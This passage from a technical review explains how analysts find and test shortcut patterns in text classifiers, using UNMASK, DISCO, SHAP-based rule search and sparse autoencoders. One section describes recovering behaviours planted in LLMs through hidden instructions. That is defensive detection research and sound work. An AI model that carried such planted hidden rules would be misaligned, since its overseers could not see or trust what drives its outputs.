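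Deleting a rating also shortens the review and changes how it ends. To account for this, the analyst can delete an equally short, irrelevant phrase from the same reviews and subtract the effect of that deletion from the effect of deleting the rating. If deleting the rating has only a small effect, the classifier may ignore ratings, or it may have enough other evidence without them. Replacing the rating with a false one, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues did, helps distinguish these cases.

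### How UNMASK finds and tests patterns

A paired test requires a suspected shortcut to check. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava published UNMASK, a program that automatically finds suspected shortcuts and then tests them. Their main experiment used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

The search begins by giving GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels. GPT-4o proposes up to five surface patterns per batch, and each proposal must include a line of code that returns true or false for any example. The code for "negation in the second sentence" checks for any of 21 words such as "never", "not" and "don't". Another line checks whether the second sentence is more than 1.5 times as long as the first.

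GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for MNLI. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each pattern's code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote any code that didn't. Merging near-duplicates left 172 patterns.

The program then tests each pattern for an association with each of the three labels. That makes 516 tests, of which about 26 would pass at the usual 5% level even if no association were real. UNMASK therefore corrects for the number of tests and requires the association to appear again in the 30% of examples it held back. It also requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5, meaning that the odds of the label are at least 1.5 times as high among examples with the pattern as among those without it. The program ranks the surviving patterns by strength, frequency and precision, drops those that largely overlap with a better one, and keeps the top ten.

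The statistics so far describe only the data. The first check on the classifier is to test it on examples that contain the pattern but have a different true label from the one the pattern suggests. If the classifier relies on the pattern, it should predict the suggested label too often on these examples. Both classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa (a 2019 refinement of BERT), did so for all ten patterns.

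Finally, GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the true label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without being given the true label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again. A pattern counts as exploited if, in a paired test on the accepted edits, removing it lowers the probability of the suggested label by more than three percentage points on average, with $p<0.01$. Generating and checking everything cost less than ten dollars.

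### What the tests found on sentence pairs

Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts for three separately trained copies of each model. These are five of the ten:

| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | confirmed | confirmed |
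| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | confirmed | confirmed |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | confirmed | confirmed |
| "Is", "was", "are" or "there" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | confirmed | not confirmed |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | not confirmed | not confirmed |

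The row for negation answers the earlier question about "never" by showing that BERT did rely on such words. No list of top words could contain the patterns in the rows for shared words and sentence length, because those patterns are relations between two sentences.

Both models learned from the same data, so counting words in that data could not have predicted where they would differ. For the pattern with an odds ratio of 5.39, the test of RoBERTa on 78 pairs found practically no effect ($p=0.91$), which is good evidence that a model can ignore a strong correlation.

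Ravuru and Srivastava draw the same lesson from the pattern with the odds ratio of 10.01, which neither model appeared to use, but the evidence there is much weaker. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns that passed. It failed because only 27 pairs were available. They calculate that a test of that size would detect an effect like the one they measured only 34% of the time. That figure matches a 5% significance level, and at UNMASK's 1% level the chance is roughly 15%. Detecting the effect 80% of the time would require about 120 pairs. The result therefore does not show that BERT ignores the pattern.

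Results on a separate test set, HANS, support the finding on shared words. In each HANS sentence pair, the second sentence reuses words from the first, whether or not the first implies it. BERT scored 52.4%, barely above guessing. Retraining it to depend less on the confirmed patterns raised its score to as much as 65.0%.

### Identity terms in online comments

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Classifiers trained on it tend to treat the mention of a social group as a sign of toxicity. Annotators had marked mentions of eight identity groups, so the patterns UNMASK discovered could be compared with these annotations.

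The ten single words most strongly associated with a label, found by a simple count, were all insults and included none of the eight groups. UNMASK's ten patterns covered six of the groups, missing only "male" and "female". UNMASK did better partly because one pattern can contain a list of words. "Black", "white" and similar terms may each be too rare or too weakly associated with the label to reach a top ten, but a pattern such as "mentions race or ethnicity" combines them. Grouping words this way would also help with the planted country names.

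Removing references to race or ethnicity lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by around 50 points. This overstates the effect of those words alone, because GPT-4o tries to remove every suspect pattern in a comment at once. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the rest, nine of the ten patterns still passed for BERT. The exception was interjections and exclamations.

The comparison with single words does not show that UNMASK is better than LIME or SHAP, because Ravuru and Srivastava ran neither method, and a count of words in the training data is not an attribution score. An aggregated list of LIME scores might also have found some of the identity terms.

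### Why did no sentiment pattern pass?

UNMASK confirmed no shortcuts in sentiment classification. Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 patterns, the eight from IMDB mentioned earlier and five from SST2, and none passed. The average drop in probability was 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST2.

All the patterns were lists of sentiment words such as "terrible" and "worst". Ravuru and Srivastava had expected them to fail, because such words correlate with the label by expressing the sentiment that the task measures. They think the result confirms that the test works.

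That reasoning confuses whether a word is a legitimate reason for a prediction with whether the model relies on it. "Terrible" is a legitimate reason to call a review negative, but the paired test is supposed to measure whether BERT relies on the word. A sentiment classifier that didn't use it would be very strange.

The editing rule is the more likely explanation. GPT-4o had to remove the listed words, keep the review negative and avoid replacing them with unlisted synonyms. It might turn "a terrible film" into "a film I wanted to walk out of". If BERT recognizes both as negative, its probability stays the same. In a long IMDB review, the remaining text may be enough for BERT to recognize the review as negative anyway. The test shows that BERT can do without these words when a text expresses the same opinion in another way, but BERT may still rely heavily on them when they are present.

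Two other results from the same work support this reading. First, on CivilComments, a pattern of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" also expresses what the task measures, yet it passed with the largest effect, a drop of 66.8 points. So a word's connection to the task does not by itself lead to a null result. Second, erasing the internal directions associated with the eight tested IMDB patterns cut BERT's accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%. This erasure removes more than the words themselves, but the drop suggests that BERT uses much of the information those words carry.

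None of the ten patterns that UNMASK selected for IMDB was a rating, either. GPT-4o may not have proposed one, or the ranking may have discarded it. The null result therefore does not cover ratings, the best-documented shortcut in these reviews.

### Limits of coded patterns and edits

UNMASK can only find patterns that fit in a line of code, which mostly excludes sarcasm, topic and writing style. For the planted shortcut based on the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, a program could at best detect a few words typical of each writer.

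A pattern's code can also differ from its description. One IMDB pattern is described as "favorite" with negation nearby, but its code looks for "favorite" or "favorites" and, anywhere in the review, for strings such as "no". Since the code does not require whole words, "know" and "another" also count. Nearly every long review therefore meets the second condition, so the pattern effectively tests only for "favorite".

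The edits can make an effect look too small or too large. Ravuru and Srivastava give an example in which the second sentence uses "neither", "nor" and "no one" to deny that temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda. GPT-4o rewrote the denial with "cannot" and "unknown". The program accepted this as a removal of negation because "cannot" is not among the 21 words in the code. The edit kept the meaning but also the negation, so a classifier that reacts to negation in general would barely change its output, and the effect would look too small.

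Other edits change the text so much that its true label changes. A human reviewer judged that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the true label. For the sentence pairs, 45 of 50 kept it, and the failures mostly drifted towards "neutral". An edit that weakens a contradiction should lower the probability of "contradiction", so these failures make an effect look too large. Each edited pair is also compared only with its original, with no control edit to measure the effect of rewriting itself.

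### Searching for word sequences

Another way to find suspects is to go through all the frequent word sequences in the training data. Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, measure how strongly each sequence $s$ goes with a prediction $y$ of the classifier:

$$\text{NPMI}(s,y)=\frac{\log\bigl(P(y\mid s)/P(y)\bigr)}{-\log P(s,y)}$$

The result is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. This measure gives higher scores to common sequences. Suppose the classifier classifies half of all reviews as negative. A sequence that occurs in 40% of reviews, all of them classified as negative, gets 0.76. An actor's name that occurs in 0.3% of reviews, also all classified as negative, gets only 0.12.

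DISCO then tests whether the sequence causes the prediction. It keeps the sequence and replaces the text around it with other passages from the data that the classifier is nearly undecided about. If the average probability of the original prediction is still above 0.7, DISCO accepts the sequence as a rule. UNMASK instead removes a pattern from texts that contain it.

For BERT on full movie reviews, 228 of 350 frequent sequences passed the correlation test, and 154 of those also passed the causal test. For SST2, 67 of 125 passed the first test and 17 passed both. The rules included "because he's" for negative reviews and "in its" for positive sentences. Anyone who saw these words highlighted in one explanation would probably take them for noise. If the rules are right, some words that look sporadic consistently push predictions in one direction.

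The test texts are a reason for doubt. One begins "with rare birds in its with the shipping news before it". As with LIME's masked copies, the classifier may not treat such a fragment the way it treats real sentences.

To test whether DISCO finds known shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues planted four-word sequences such as "ike hurricane october precipitation" in the training data. When a sequence was in 80% of the texts and matched one label 90% of the time, DISCO recovered all of them on MultiRC, a reading comprehension task, but did poorly on SST2. The planted sequences were far more common than any shortcut one would expect to miss. It is also unclear how much the models relied on them, because Zhang and colleagues mention an 18.8% loss of performance in the abstract but describe the effect on test performance as minimal in the results section.

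Zhang and colleagues also compared their rules with LIME. On a scale where 1 means that LIME ranks the rule's words at the top, the most widely applicable rules averaged 0.84 to 0.91 across three datasets. Sequences that had passed only the correlation test scored about the same, at 0.84 to 0.92. LIME therefore gave high ranks to the words that DISCO selected for testing, but its scores did not show which sequences would pass.

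### Using SHAP totals to look for rules

SHAP can also guide the search for rules directly. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, tested this on larger language models, using properties of topics instead of words. Each model rated thousands of topics on 11 properties, such as how common or controversial they are, and then wrote an explanation of each one. Hidden instructions made the model follow a rule, such as writing several paragraphs if the topic was uncommon and fairly positive. The task was to recover the rule from the ratings and measurements of the explanations, such as their length.

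The method, RuleSHAP, computes SHAP scores for every topic and combines them into one total per property:

$$\rho_i=\text{mean}\,|\phi_i|+\text{standard deviation of}\,|\phi_i|$$

Adding the standard deviation raises the ranking of properties that matter a lot but only occasionally. The rare actor's name had a mean score one-tenth that of a function word, but its total is now higher, at 0.017 compared with 0.012.

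RuleSHAP then builds decision trees in which properties with larger totals are more likely to appear. It turns each path through a tree into a rule and keeps the rules that best predict the measurement, again favouring those made of properties with larger totals.

Averaged over five models, RuleSHAP ranked the exact rule first for 57% of the 14 planted combinations of a rule and a measurement, compared with 31% for RuleFit, an older method that does not use SHAP. RuleSHAP's figure fell to about 18% when its tree-building step did not use SHAP totals. The hardest rules applied to separate ranges of a rating, such as 1, 3 and 5 but not 2 and 4. RuleSHAP ranked only 40% of those first.

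The improvement is smaller in practice than these figures suggest. When Sovrano measured how well the top rule picked out the right topics, whatever its wording, the two methods scored nearly the same (0.76 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect). RuleSHAP also returned about 1,550 rules per model, so an analyst would still have to decide which to test. It can find rules only about properties that somebody chose to rate.

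### Looking for recurring features inside the network

A sparse autoencoder looks for patterns in the classifier's internal values, rather than in the text as all these searches do, so nobody has to think of the patterns in advance.

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used one on a BERT classifier that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. At a given layer, BERT represents each token by a list of 768 numbers, $h$. The sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts this list into a longer one, $z$, and then tries to rebuild the original:

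$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. In this case $z$ had 6,144 entries, of which only eight could be active for any token. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants $b$ to make $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. With so few active entries, the network does best if each entry, called a feature, represents something that recurs.

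People work out what a feature means from the tokens that activate it. One feature in the news classifier responded to the first number in a sports score, and another to Nintendo game consoles. To find the interesting features among thousands, Kerrigan and colleagues rank them by how the classifier handles the articles where they are active. For example, a user can search for the features whose articles are most often about technology but labeled as business by the classifier.

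Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that such a ranking shows only correlation. The features' meanings are also less consistent than the best examples suggest. One feature responded most strongly to space shuttles, but it also responded less strongly to "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. Five doctoral students who tried the tool found it useful, though some doubted the quality of the features.

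### Switching features off

An intervention can show whether the classifier uses a feature. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) sets one feature to zero, passes the rebuilt values through the rest of the network, and counts how many predictions change. This is similar to switching off attention heads, but features are easier to interpret.

The average effect of an intervention depends on which texts it covers. In the ClassifSAE experiments on the language model GPT-J, a typical feature was active in about 10% of texts, and switching it off flipped about 12% of the predictions in those texts. Averaged over all texts, that is just over 1%, which would make the feature look unimportant. In a paired test on words, the effect should likewise be averaged over the texts that contain the pattern, with the pattern's prevalence given separately.

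ClassifSAE trains the autoencoder together with a small classifier, which encourages a few features to capture what matters for the task. Le Bail and colleagues compared it with HI-Concept, which trains its features to have a strong effect on the output. On six of seven classifiers, switching off a HI-Concept feature flipped more predictions than switching off a ClassifSAE feature. But on all seven, the texts that activated each ClassifSAE feature resembled one another more closely. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods require a compromise between how much features affect predictions and how well people can understand them.

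That measure of understanding is a poor fit for shortcuts, however, because it gives high scores to features whose texts have similar meanings. A feature for "4/10" would be active in reviews of every sort of film, so it would score badly even though its meaning is clear.

### Features of an AI-text detector

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built classifiers from features described in words. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google language model, to tell human from machine writing, and trained sparse autoencoders on four of its layers to extract features. Another Google model, Gemini, was given ten documents for each feature and described the feature in at most 20 words. It then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each of 50 documents. Features whose predicted responses matched the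 actual ones well enough went into a simple linear classifier.

The results for academic peer reviews look very much like a list of shortcuts:

| Feature | Human reviews | Machine reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Double colon after a bold section header | 11 | 54,293 (GPT-4o) |
| Opening square bracket in a list or string | 7 | 22,541 (Llama) |
| Closing parenthesis followed by a period or similar | 45,779 | 30 |

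The detectors were almost perfect on this collection, which had already made Dugan and colleagues suspect that the task was artificially easy. They argue that a detector may have good reason to use a formatting habit if machine-written text has it in every context, so they do not conclude that all the features are spurious. People still have to judge each feature case by case, and a list of features helps them do that.

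They also tested the descriptions with a form of paired intervention, in which Gemini rewrote documents to remove one described feature at a time. They then compared the change in the detector's output with the feature's calculated importance. The rank correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 on peer reviews but only 0.36 to 0.62 on a more varied collection of texts.

This experiment also measured how much the edits accidentally changed other features. For one version of the detector on the varied collection, the average shift was 0.25 for the features that Gemini had tried to remove and 0.22 for the others, so the edits were barely targeted. Restricting the detector to well-described features made the edits more targeted, with average shifts of 0.63 and 0.27. Ravuru and Srivastava mention the same problem in their edits but did not measure it.

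The descriptions of the features are hypotheses too. A model may describe a feature as responding to "the name Tom" even if it responds to "Tom" only when "Hello" comes first. If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, checking the description will not reveal the mistake. In an informal test, Dugan and colleagues turned some descriptions into search patterns and compared the matches with the features' responses. About half the descriptions were nearly perfect, and the other half were too broad to varying degrees.

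### What LIME and SHAP can still contribute

All these methods need a suspected shortcut to test, so attribution scores are still useful for finding candidates. The best evidence for this comes from outside text classification. In Sovrano's experiment, SHAP totals greatly improved the search for planted rules. In the audio study by Bolaños and colleagues, the search for recurring sounds precisely identified three of the four shortcuts the classifiers had learned. It identified the fourth as a continuous sound, when the real cue was wind. It found no shortcuts in classifiers that had not learned one.

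One advantage of attribution scores over a language model's suggestions is that they come from the classifier under investigation. GPT-4o tends to propose the kinds of patterns people already write about. None of UNMASK's ten IMDB patterns was a rating, but Ebert and colleagues found ratings by grouping explanations. LIME's list of frequent tokens in the hospital notes pointed to the redaction marks, which few people would have suspected in advance.

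A highlighted word is usually too narrow to test by itself. Someone who sees "4" and "10" near the top of an explanation should turn them into a broader pattern, such as any rating below five, and write code to find it. The code can count how often the pattern occurs and select texts for a paired test. An analyst who already suspects a pattern, such as actors' names or identity terms, can go straight to the test. The test is worth running even if the LIME or SHAP score is low, because redundant cues can hide a pattern that the classifier uses.

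The test should use a random sample of all the texts that contain the pattern, excluding the ones that first raised the suspicion. If an analyst edits only the reviews in which LIME gave the rating a high score, the average change will be too large, because those are the reviews where masking the rating had the largest effect.
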